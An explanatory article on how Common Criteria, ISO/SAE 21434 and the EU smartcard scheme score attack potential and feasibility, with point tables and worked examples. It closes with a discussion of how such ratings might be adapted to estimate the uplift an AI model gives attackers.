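# Attack potential and attack feasibility ratings in Common Criteria and ISO/SAE 21434, and their use for estimating AI uplift

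## Why deliberate attacks are rated by effort

An attack potential rating is a score for the effort a deliberate attack on a product requires, with higher scores for harder attacks. The method comes from Common Criteria, the international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. The car industry has adopted it in ISO/SAE 21434, its cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. That standard rates attack feasibility instead, which is higher when an attack takes less effort. Under both standards, an analyst considers how long the attack takes, how skilled the attacker must be, what the attacker must know about the target, and what access and equipment the attack needs.

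Engineers who deal with accidents usually work with the frequency of the bad event rather than effort. This works well for parts that wear out, but badly for people trying to break in.

### Failure rates and adversaries

Suppose 1,000 sensors run for 10,000 hours each and 20 of them fail. That is one failure per 500,000 hours of operation, and a carmaker can use this rate to predict roughly how many sensors will fail in next year's cars. The prediction holds as long as the conditions of use stay similar, because how a sensor wears out doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from its failure.

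The prediction fails when there is an adversary. A million cars may carry the same software flaw for years without one breach, but once somebody publishes a way to exploit it, all of them are open to attack the same day. The earlier clean record gave no information about the flaw. Attackers also adapt. If an office fits a better lock to its safe, the burglar turns to the hinges or to the clerk who knows the combination, and statistics about picked locks then describe a route burglars have less reason to take.

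*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examines how far the analogy between security and reliability holds. A security breach corresponds to a failure and a vulnerability to a fault, but time is harder to fit into the analogy. Reliability engineers count failures per hour of use because use puts stress on the system. For a reactor protection system, which sits idle until something goes wrong, they may count failures per demand. Neither count suits intentional breaches, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without one, however weak it is.

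They proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort, where reliability theory uses time. Mean time to failure would become mean effort to the next breach, with effort combining money, elapsed time, experience and ability. This handles cases where the system's hours of operation are irrelevant. An attacker can practise for weeks on a different system of the same kind. An insider can plant a hidden fault before the system runs. A bribe takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* defines effort similarly, in terms of education, skill and experience, the resources used, and several kinds of time, from computing time to hours of labour.

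Littlewood and colleagues still described security in terms of probability. A system's owner would like to know the chance that it will go its whole life without a breach. They argued that estimating this chance requires knowing how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will apply over time. They set aside the second question because data on it are hard to get and vary with the application, and because resistance to a given amount of effort seemed to them a more natural way to describe a system.

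Common Criteria and ISO/SAE 21434 also rate attacks by effort, but more crudely than Littlewood and colleagues proposed. An evaluator gives each attack one score for the least effort that suffices, whereas Littlewood and colleagues wanted a whole distribution of effort to breach. Nobody had the data for such a distribution in 1993, so they advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study. Counting past attacks is therefore useful where attacks are plentiful and similar, but it can't be used to rate a smartcard that has not yet gone on sale.

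The score reflects the *least* effort an attack requires because an attacker can choose among routes. The easiest path therefore determines the rating of the whole threat, according to *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry on the car standard by the software vendor itemis. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives an example in which an attacker wants passing cars to receive a false, lower speed limit. Taking control of the roadside unit gets the lowest of five feasibility grades, and impersonating the authority that sets the limit rates only slightly higher. Faking the traffic conditions that the roadside equipment reacts to gets the highest grade, so hardening the unit against a takeover would do little to stop this attacker.

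### The two standards

Common Criteria exists so that buyers can compare the results of independent security evaluations. A sponsor, often the manufacturer, commissions the evaluation from a laboratory. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999), the early handbook for evaluators, the sponsor must supply the evidence, such as design documents and test records, although the developer usually writes most of it. The evaluators examine the target of evaluation (TOE), which is the product or the part of it that the evaluation covers. They report their verdict and reasons to an evaluation authority, which runs the scheme and monitors the quality of the work. A successful evaluation ends in a certificate, but according to Common Criteria (2022), an evaluation has meaning only for the security properties examined and the methods used. Evaluators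 use attack potential when they find a weakness and have to decide whether an attacker of the strength being considered could exploit it.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the cybersecurity engineering of electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, from first concept to decommissioning. Carmakers buy many of these systems from suppliers, so the standard provides for an agreement between customer and supplier on who does which security task. The feasibility rating is part of the standard's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which analysts work out what an attacker could damage, by what route, and how large the risk is. The standard is influential largely because of UN Regulation No. 155, which makes a cybersecurity management system a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The regulation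 does not require carmakers to use ISO/SAE 21434, but they can use it to build such a system.

### The five factors

A burglar who wants to open an office safe faces all five factors.

| Factor | What it covers | The safe |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long the attacker has to work, preparation included | One evening of drilling, or weeks of trying combinations |
| Specialist expertise | General skill with this type of product or attack | Understanding how combination locks work |
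| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Knowing where this model's steel is thinnest |
| Window of opportunity | The access that the attack needs, and how hard it is to get unnoticed | Two undisturbed hours in the office at night |
| Equipment | The tools, hardware or software that the attack needs | A hand drill from a shop, or a device built for this one lock |

Expertise and knowledge of the target are easy to confuse. A locksmith has plenty of expertise but may know nothing about a particular lock's design if the manufacturer keeps its drawings secret. A former employee of the manufacturer may know the design well without having any skill at opening locks.

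An attacker can also trade one factor for another. The 1999 Common Criteria methodology gives the example of expertise or equipment replacing time. A power drill opens the safe faster than working the dial, but it makes noise, so the burglar needs a better window of opportunity. Analysts therefore give points to each factor and add them up, because a figure for time alone would leave out this drawback.

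Window of opportunity, the least intuitive of the five factors, concerns the risk of discovery as much as the time available. If the burglar can carry the safe home, he can work on it undisturbed for a month. The 1999 methodology treats a smartcard in the attacker's possession the same way. Evaluators ignore the factor when longer access does not make detection more likely.

### From computers to cars

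The 1999 methodology already included all five factors, although it called the fourth "access to the TOE" and evaluators graded it by duration, from minutes to months. It presented the scoring as a guideline meant to remove some of the subjectivity from the evaluator's judgement, and an evaluator who thought it inappropriate could use another approach and justify it. The nations that recognise one another's certificates maintained the methodology, and ISO and IEC republished it as ISO/IEC 18045. According to Common Criteria, the ISO/IEC text came first for the 2022 edition.

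Research projects carried the method into the car industry. EVITA, a European project on the networks inside vehicles, examined how someone might misuse 18 functions of a connected car, including automatic emergency calls and electronic toll payment. Its analysts drew a tree of possible routes to each of the attacker's goals and rated the routes with the Common Criteria factors, which by then included "window of opportunity" as the fourth factor. EVITA dates the resulting report to December 2009. HEAVENS, another risk assessment framework for vehicles, followed. Abouelnaga and Jakobs compare the two as possible ways for a carmaker to comply with the new standard, which they read as specifying what analysts must do but not how.

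ISO and the engineering society SAE began joint work on ISO/SAE 21434 in 2016 and released it in August 2021. It replaced SAE's earlier guidebook, J3061, and its contents were entirely reworked. Its effort-based rating refers directly to ISO/IEC 18045, so a supplier who rates an attack on a brake controller today considers essentially the same five factors as a laboratory that tested an operating system in 1999. The car standard also permits two other ways of rating feasibility, but itemis describes the effort-based one as the most common at the concept stage.

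### What a rating does not claim

A low attack potential score for the safe means that a person with modest skill could open it in an evening with a shop-bought drill. The score does not measure how often attempts succeed or whether anyone wants the contents.

The 1999 methodology discusses whether motivation could fill this gap, and lists it with expertise and resources as a factor in attack potential. A strong motive can make an attack more likely, reflect the value of the protected asset, and lead an attacker to acquire more skill and better tools. But the methodology concludes that, except at the two extremes, it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, and its scoring table has no row for motivation.

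EVITA handled intent by assuming, to be on the safe side, that somebody will carry out every attack that is possible and promises any benefit. An attack then succeeds if the attacker can muster more effort than the system can withstand. This rule is reasonable for a designer deciding what to protect, but as a forecast it would predict far too many attacks, since plenty of feasible and mildly profitable crimes never happen.

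Even so, EVITA's analysts wanted a probability for their risk calculation, so they inverted the effort scale. They reasoned that an attack needing less effort has a higher relative probability because more people can carry it out. This ranking is plausible, but it depends on how many capable attackers the analysts expected there to be. Its five grades also only give an order, so a grade of 4 does not mean twice the probability of a grade of 2.

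ISO and SAE avoid the word "likelihood" in their definitions, which describe risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact, the size of the damage. Readers easily reintroduce the word. Abouelnaga and Jakobs, for example, summarise the same calculation using the feasibility rating as the "likelihood" of the attack path.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the difference that access to an AI model makes to what an actor can do. Estimating it requires a baseline, meaning the resources the actor has without that model, such as the internet, ordinary tools and older models. The choice of baseline can change the estimate. If a web search already reveals a safe's weak point, a model that explains the same weak point adds little or nothing at that step. If the baseline excludes the internet, the same explanation could appear to help a great deal.

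Attack ratings already contain a baseline, although the standards do not call it that. The 1999 Common Criteria methodology counts equipment as standard if the attacker can readily obtain it, such as internet downloads and simple attack scripts. It also notes that skill and equipment usually go together, because a weak attacker can do little with good tools, but that this link fails once other people build tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. What an attacker can readily obtain depends on the year. itemis says feasibility almost always rises as new tools, published exploits and new knowledge reduce the effort, so an attack path that looked hard at the concept stage may be trivial some years later.

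Analysts could treat an AI model in the same way, as another resource that attackers can get. They might be able to estimate how much the model reduces the effort an attack demands by rating a harmful task twice, once with the baseline resources and once with the model added, and comparing the two ratings factor by factor. In the safe example, a model might supply some of the expertise and save some of the time, but it is much less clear how it would help an attacker get two undisturbed hours in the office.

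Neither standard provides for such a double rating, and no published method appears to carry one out with the five factors. It would extend the method, and it fits awkwardly because the standards rate an attack by the minimum effort it requires, whereas uplift is specific to an actor. A model may greatly help a novice along one route without changing the lowest score, because an easier route was already available.

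## Rating an attack in a Common Criteria evaluation

Rating an attack twice, with and without an AI model, would have to start from the single rating that Common Criteria evaluators already make. They give the attack points for each of the five factors, add the points up, and compare the total with the strength of attacker that the product must resist. If an attacker of that strength could carry out the attack, the product fails.

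The points and thresholds are in an annex of non-binding guidance near the end of the November 2022 Common Criteria methodology. CCMB, the board that maintains the texts, corrects several cross-references in the annex in its *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), but does not change the points or thresholds.

Most new evaluations now follow the 2022 edition. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a security company's summary of the official policy, gives 30 June 2024 as the last day for starting most evaluations under the previous version. Evaluations that must match a published set of requirements exactly have until the end of 2026. A newer edition of the part on assurance requirements, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026, but the points are defined in the separate methodology.

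### The attacker a product must resist

Before the evaluation, the developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, the environment it will be used in, and which requirements the developer claims it meets. One of these requirements comes from AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria family for vulnerability analysis. Its five levels determine how strong an attacker the product must resist and how thoroughly evaluators must search for weaknesses.

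| AVA_VAN level | Attacker to resist | How evaluators look for weaknesses | Assurance levels that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Search of public information | EAL1 |
| 2 | Basic | Public search and an unstructured analysis of the developer's documents | EAL2, EAL3 |
| 3 | Enhanced-Basic | Public search and a focused analysis of the parts that raise concern | EAL4 |
| 4 | Moderate | Public search and a methodical analysis, planned in advance | EAL5 |
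| 5 | High | Public search and a methodical analysis, planned in advance | EAL6, EAL7 |

The last column refers to the evaluation assurance levels (EALs), seven predefined packages that each combine an AVA_VAN level with other requirements, such as those on design documents and testing.

Developers can choose their AVA_VAN level using the same point system that evaluators use later. Common Criteria advises them to list the attacks that must not succeed, score each one, and take the highest score. If the hardest attack on the list is rated Moderate, the developer needs AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

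### Finding the weaknesses

Evaluators get their first leads while reading the developer's documents. For example, an interface's specification may be so complicated that the programmers could easily have made mistakes. The evaluators note the interface as an area of concern and investigate further.

Evaluators also search public sources. Under Common Criteria, they should know what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists at the two lowest AVA_VAN levels. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search should include conference papers and university theses. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, adds that evaluators must report which vulnerability databases they searched and should list their search terms and their criteria for dismissing results as irrelevant.

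Searching public sources can greatly change an attack's rating. The Japanese agency IPA, in its guide for evaluators and developers, describes a product that encrypts data and seems to give an attacker no way to get the key. A web search turns up ways to read a computer's memory, where the key is likely to be. Finding the key in so much data still looks very hard, but another search leads to a 2008 conference paper with an algorithm for it. The algorithm might be impractical, but a third search finds aeskeyfind, a program that demonstrates it. An evaluator who stopped after the first search would have rated the effort far too high.

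Weaknesses can also combine. In another of IPA's examples, one interface would expose protected data to anyone who could alter a configuration file, but it provides no way to alter it. A second interface lets attackers alter some files but gives no access to the data. Each looks harmless alone, but an attacker might use the second to change the configuration file and then read the data through the first.

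Evaluators next drop the weaknesses that the stated operating conditions exclude. If the security target assumes that only authorised users can get near the machine, a weakness that requires tampering with the hardware may no longer count. Buyers therefore have to check whether their own conditions match the assumptions, since a machine in an unlocked room may be open to attacks that the evaluators left out. Evaluators also disregard flaws that don't compromise any security function claimed in the security target. For example, a flaw that lets an outsider crash the product doesn't count as a vulnerability if the claimed functions keep working as described.

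### The points

For each remaining weakness, evaluators write one or more attack scenarios, which describe step by step how an attacker would exploit it. They score each scenario on all the effort from discovering the weakness to showing once that the attack works. Smartcard evaluators use a different table that rates discovery and repetition separately.

The rating must also include all the effort needed for the attack to succeed. If an experiment reveals only a few bytes of a secret key, evaluators must add the effort of obtaining the rest, for example by trying all the remaining combinations.

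Elapsed time earns the following points:

| Time needed, up to | 1 day | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

The other four factors have named levels:

| Factor | Level | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist expertise | Layman | No particular expertise | 0 |
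| | Proficient | Familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product | 3 |
| | Expert | Familiar with the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, with known attacks, and with techniques for devising new ones | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | Expert skill in clearly different fields, for separate steps of the attack | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | Available to anyone, for example on the internet | 0 |
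| | Restricted | Held by the developer and shared with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| | Sensitive | Open only to members of particular teams at the developer | 7 |
| | Critical | Known to a few individuals who strictly need it | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | No risk of detection, and no difficulty in getting enough samples of the product | 0 |
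| | Easy | Less than a day of access and fewer than 10 samples | 1 |
| | Moderate | Less than a month of access and fewer than 100 samples | 4 |
| | Difficult | At least a month of access or at least 100 samples | 10 |
| | None | Not enough access or samples to complete the attack | Not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard | Readily available, such as a simple attack script or a downloaded tool | 0 |
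| | Specialised | Obtainable without undue effort, such as power analysis tools or a more extensive attack program | 4 |
| | Bespoke | Specially produced, restricted in distribution, or very expensive | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | Different bespoke equipment for separate steps of the attack | 9 |

Samples matter because some attacks destroy the product. An attacker who ruins 50 chips before succeeding needs 51 chips, and the developer may control who can get them.

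The "None" level has no points because it ends the calculation. Common Criteria gives the example of a site with regular patrols, where an attack that needs two weeks of undetected access is impossible however skilled the attacker is. Evaluators can't apply this level if the product is reachable over a network or if they don't know where it will be installed.

Evaluators may choose a value between two levels. An attack that needs 20 samples is only just outside the "easy" range, so they can give it more than 1 point but fewer than 4. If the developer has slightly altered a public design, evaluators can likewise choose a value between 0 and 3 for knowledge.

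Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for particular technologies. An evaluation authority can also prescribe another approach. The verdict depends on the total number of points, although it is debatable whether points for such different things can be meaningfully added.

### From points to a verdict

The total places the attack in one of five bands, which are named after the strength of attacker it requires.

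| Total | Band | Product passes at | Product fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No level | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 | No level |

A Basic attacker can carry out attacks rated up to 9 points, an Enhanced-Basic attacker up to 13, and so on. A product fails if the attacker it must resist could carry out a successful attack. Common Criteria gives the example of a developer who chose AVA_VAN.5 for a product that can be defeated by an attack rated 21 points. The product fails because it resists Moderate attackers but not High ones, as AVA_VAN.5 requires. It would have passed at AVA_VAN.4 with the same flaw.

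No single factor can raise an attack's rating to High. Elapsed time adds the most points, up to 19, so an attack that takes years but needs no skill, secrets, special access or equipment falls one point short. Putting an attack beyond a Basic attacker takes only 10 points. Critical knowledge is enough alone because it adds 11, and so is difficult access or an elapsed time of more than two months, since each adds at least 10. Expertise and equipment are not enough alone, because they add at most 8 and 9 points.

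### Worked examples

In IPA's first example, an expert takes an attack tool from the internet, adapts it to the product, and succeeds within two weeks. In the second, an experienced person downloads a tool that already works on the product and succeeds easily. IPA wrote its guide for an earlier edition of the methodology, but the points it uses in both examples match those in the 2022 table.

| Factor | Expert adapts a public tool | Experienced person uses a ready-made tool |
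|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two weeks: 2 | Less than a day: 0 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

The first attack scores 2 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. At EAL1 to EAL3, the product only has to resist Basic attackers, who can carry out attacks scoring up to 9, so this attack does not make it fail. At EAL4, it has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers, who can carry out attacks scoring up to 13, so it fails. The second attack scores 3, so it makes the product fail at every level.

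According to IPA, the two cases differ in whether a ready-to-use tool is available on the internet. Such a tool may rely on a very sophisticated method, but its user doesn't need to understand the method. Using a tool that someone else built lowers the attack's score by 9 points: 2 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment.

Small changes to the attack can also change the verdict in the first example. If the expert needed three weeks, time would earn 4 points instead of 2, the total would rise to 14, and the product would pass at EAL4. If the tool worked without adaptation but still needed an expert and two weeks, the total would drop to 8 and the product would fail even at EAL1.

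A third example, from Common Criteria, shows how evaluators can calculate elapsed time. Users of a computer system choose a pass number of four to six digits. They can't repeat a digit or use a sequence such as 7654. The evaluators assume the worst case, a four-digit number, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Removing the seven rising and seven falling sequences leaves 5,026.

The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong entry, but it resets the count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore try five numbers every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average the attacker has to try half the numbers, 2,513, which takes about 42 hours.

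The example attack takes 42 hours and assumes easy access, which adds 1 point for time and 1 for access. It adds no points for expertise, equipment or knowledge of the product, because a layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge can carry it out. The total should therefore be 2, which is in the Basic band. Common Criteria gives a total of 1 and describes it as too low for Basic, although the band starts at 0. The mistake doesn't change the result, because the product fails at every level either way.

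### Choices that change the score

IPA's first example doesn't specify the expert's access to the product or knowledge of it. IPA fills such gaps with the conditions least favourable to the product, so it assumes unlimited access and public information, which both score zero. If an evaluator had assumed moderate access instead, the total would have been 16 and the product would have passed at EAL4. The default prevents evaluators from crediting a product with protection that nobody has shown it to have.

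Evaluators must also distinguish general expertise from knowledge of the target. The level of knowledge depends on how well the developer guards the information. An open-source design earns no points, but a similar design may count as sensitive if a company shows it to only one team.

The easiest mistake is to count the same difficulty under both headings. IPA describes two ways for an expert to attack a flaw specific to one product. The expert can reverse-engineer the product using public information, which takes a long time, or obtain secret information and develop the attack quickly. IPA gives no points for these scenarios, but suppose that the first takes two months and the second takes a week with sensitive documents, both with standard equipment and unlimited access:

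- Reverse engineering: 7 for time + 6 for expertise + 0 for knowledge = 13.
- Secret documents: 1 for time + 6 for expertise + 7 for knowledge = 14.

At AVA_VAN.3 the product would resist the second attack but fail because of the first. The reverse engineering does not get 7 extra points for sensitive knowledge, even though the expert ends up knowing secret details of the design, because the expert learned them through two months of work that the rating already counts.

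Needing several people or several kinds of information doesn't automatically raise an attack's score. If an attack requires both restricted and sensitive information, evaluators count only the higher level. A team of proficient people still counts as proficient. Evaluators should use the "multiple experts" level only when the attack needs experts from strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

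Time can replace skill when a slow, simple method reaches the same result as a fast, difficult one. In IPA's example, a layman can guess a password by typing in guesses over a long period, or a proficient person can use many PCs and finish quickly. Common Criteria counts hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment. If the fast method takes less than a day, it scores 7 (3 for expertise and 4 for equipment), while a layman who needs three months scores 10. The lower score makes the fast method the easier attack by this measure, despite the extra skill and equipment. A product required to resist Basic attackers would therefore fail, although it would pass if evaluators considered only the layman.

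This trade isn't always possible. Extra PCs don't help against a terminal that accepts only 60 guesses an hour, as in the pass number example. More time doesn't always help either. If the system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, an attacker without the skill to speed it up never gets a usable key.

### Testing and re-scoring

The first score is an estimate, and evaluators test it by trying the attack. They can skip the test if the attack clearly requires more than the attacker in question has. They also don't need to calculate a score for a weakness that is obviously above or below the threshold. They write instructions for the tests they do run, in enough detail for others to repeat them.

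It can be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. For example, in an SQL injection, the attacker enters database commands in place of ordinary input. The product may display a plain error message even though it has executed the command. IPA suggests entering a command that takes a long time to run and checking whether the product takes longer to respond.

If the attack succeeds, the evaluators recalculate its score. IPA tells them to consider the effort from planning the test to succeeding in the attack. If they had estimated a month but needed only four days, the points for time would fall from 4 to 1, which can be enough to change the verdict.

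Evaluators don't always carry out the complete attack. Common Criteria lets them estimate the remaining effort if they have shown that they can reach something the product should protect and that an attacker could realistically finish the attack. But in some cases the only convincing proof is to carry out the whole attack and rate the resources it took.

An evaluator's effort may still differ from an attacker's, because evaluators often have design documents that the developer keeps secret. These documents can save weeks of work. When they do, a fair score would have to include points for knowledge of the target, or for the extra time an attacker would need without them.

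Finally, the evaluators compare only the successful attacks with the bands. The product fails if even one of them is within reach of the relevant attacker. Evaluators can choose a different band from the calculated one if they justify it, for instance because the attack depends on an unlikely coincidence, which the five factors don't cover.

### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

A product can pass even if evaluators break into it. If the successful attack scores above the required band, the evaluators record a residual vulnerability, a real weakness that the assumed attacker can't exploit. The flaw in IPA's first example would be residual at EAL2, so the developer could get the certificate without fixing it. Common Criteria is designed this way because buyers need different degrees of protection. IPA notes that this also means products don't have to be more secure than the buyer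 requires.

Evaluators describe residual vulnerabilities in their technical report. For each one, they must state where they learned of it, which security requirement it breaks, and the level and points for every factor. CSEC asks only for vulnerabilities in the next band up, so the report on an AVA_VAN.2 product has to include attacks of 10 to 13 points but can omit harder ones. CSEC reasons that evaluators working at that level would typically not recognise much harder attacks.

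A residual vulnerability can become exploitable even if the product doesn't change. If somebody publishes a finished version of the tool that the expert in IPA's first example had to adapt, the score falls from 12 to 3, as in the second example. IPA therefore tells evaluators to use current information instead of relying on earlier evaluations of similar products. In Sweden, evaluators should search the vulnerability databases again if 30 days have passed between their assessment and the final report.

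## Rating the discovery and the repetition of an attack separately

In IPA's two examples, the attack's rating fell from 12 points to 3 once somebody else had built a finished tool. Evaluators who use the general Common Criteria table can't show such a drop within one rating, because they score everything up to the first success as a single effort. Smartcard evaluators separately score identification, which means developing the attack and showing once that it works, and exploitation, which means repeating it on another card when the method is known. Identification may take experts several months, while a novice with their instructions may need only a day to repeat the attack.

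Common Criteria dropped this distinction in version 3.1. Smartcard evaluators kept it, according to Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), because certificate users needed to know both how hard an attack was to discover and how hard it was to repeat in order to manage their risks. A bank with a million cards in circulation, for example, has to consider what happens after someone publishes a working attack script.

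The distinction is now part of EUCC, the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The points below come from the February 2025 text of version 2 of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the final text of that version, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one.

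### The smartcard table

Identification ends with a script that describes the attack step by step. ENISA assumes that a different attacker then uses this script to carry out the exploitation. It calls this the worst case, because criminals who profit from an attack may not want to share it with their rivals. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full.

Evaluators don't count the same help twice. If the first attacker needed secret design documents, evaluators normally give points for them under identification only, because the script already contains whatever the second attacker has to know. The same applies to complex software that the first attacker wrote for the attack.

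| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
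| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (open to teams that strictly need it) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to the target | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
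| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

The number of samples replaces the window of opportunity because an attacker who owns the card is limited more by how many cards the attack uses up than by the risk of discovery. If the developer claims the chip's package as part of the protection, a package that is hard to remove can add as many as 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation.

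ENISA grades equipment mainly by purchase price. Tools costing up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised, and more expensive ones are bespoke. Its definitions of expertise fit the two phases, discovery and repetition, well. A proficient attacker can follow someone else's written procedure, while an expert can devise a new one or adapt an existing one to a different target.

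A week spent repeating an attack adds twice as many points as a week spent developing it. ENISA doesn't explain these figures, but the difference is plausible because every later attacker has to spend the time needed to repeat the attack.

Evaluators can also rate the time, the knowledge or the number of samples as "not practical", and one such entry is enough for a High rating. For example, if a bank blocks a card's keys within days of the card being lost, an attack that takes a week to extract them is useless. But if the card holds keys that work across the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile.

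The limit on samples depends on *n*, the number of products the developer expects to build. Identification becomes impractical at *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²) samples or at 2,000, whichever is lower. Exploitation becomes impractical at *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³) samples or at 500, whichever is lower. For a product with 20,000 units, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation.

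Evaluators add the points for both phases and look up the total:

| Total | Attacker the product resists | AVA_VAN levels it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 to 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 1 to 5 |

Unlike the bands of the general method, these are named after the attacker that the product keeps out.

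### A published example

ENISA gives the ratings for an attack that disturbs an imaginary chip with a laser to get past an authentication check.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the target | Under 10 samples: 0 | Under 10 samples: 0 |
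| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | – |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The total is 18, so the chip resists only Basic attackers, well short of what the market expects. *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft European standard, covers chip platforms at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, which require at least 25 and 31 points respectively.

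Developers design such platforms to withstand attackers with significant resources and skills, whom the imaginary chip would not stop.

ENISA then puts the same chip into packages that are harder to open. A package of medium difficulty adds 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, which raises the total to 21. The most difficult package adds 2 and 4 points, for a total of 24, which is still one point short of resisting a Moderate attacker. Most of the added points are for exploitation because every attacker has to open another chip, even with perfect instructions.

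### Samples that give evaluators a head start

A full attack on a well-protected card can take more time than a laboratory has. ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. Evaluators can therefore ask the developer for open samples, on which they can run their own test programs without some of the usual protections. They can also ask for samples whose secret key they already know, which lets them check partial results and stop the attack early.

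A real attacker would have to steal such a sample or find an insider to supply it, so the sample adds more points to the rating the more closely the developer guards it. Since 2013, these points have risen from 4 to 5 for sensitive samples and from 6 to 9 for critical ones.

Evaluators rate the attack twice, once as they carried it out and once for an attacker without the special sample. Suppose that without the sample, an expert (5 points) would need over a month (5), specialised equipment (3) and 50 cards (2). Identification then scores 15. With a sensitive open sample (5), the expert (5) needs the same equipment (3) but only three weeks (3) and a few cards (0), so identification scores 16. If exploitation scores the same, the evaluators use the rating without the sample, because the lower total normally counts. They discard the rating that includes the sample if the attack would be impractical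 without it, the sample is not public, and the developer formally states that users can't reach the same function on devices in the field.

This procedure is a precedent for rating an attack with and without a particular resource. Evaluators want only the lower total, but an estimate of AI uplift would need the difference between the two totals.

### One-time costs and repeated costs

Adding the scores for the two phases can hide a large difference between attacks. Suppose an expert works for over a month with specialised equipment and publishes a script that a layman can run on an ordinary PC within a day. If the attack needs only public information and a few samples, identification scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 and exploitation scores 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. The total is 18, the same as for ENISA's laser attack. Yet anyone with a PC can repeat the scripted attack, while repeating the laser attack takes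 some skill, specialised equipment and up to a week.

Identification is a one-time cost, and exploitation is a cost per repetition. If finding the method takes *F* hours and each repetition takes *R* hours, attacking *N* targets takes *F* + *N* × *R* hours. The following hours are invented, but they fit the time ratings of the two attacks:

| Attack | Finding the method | Each repetition | 1 target | 14 targets | 100 targets |
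|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 150 | 30 | 180 | 570 | 3,150 |
| Scripted | 500 | 5 | 505 | 570 | 1,000 |

For a single target, the laser attack takes much less time. Beyond 14 targets, the scripted attack takes less time, and at 100 targets it averages 10 hours per target. This calculation does not work with points, because points are not proportional to effort. A repetition that takes 50 minutes gets 0 points for time, but a thousand repetitions take over 800 hours.

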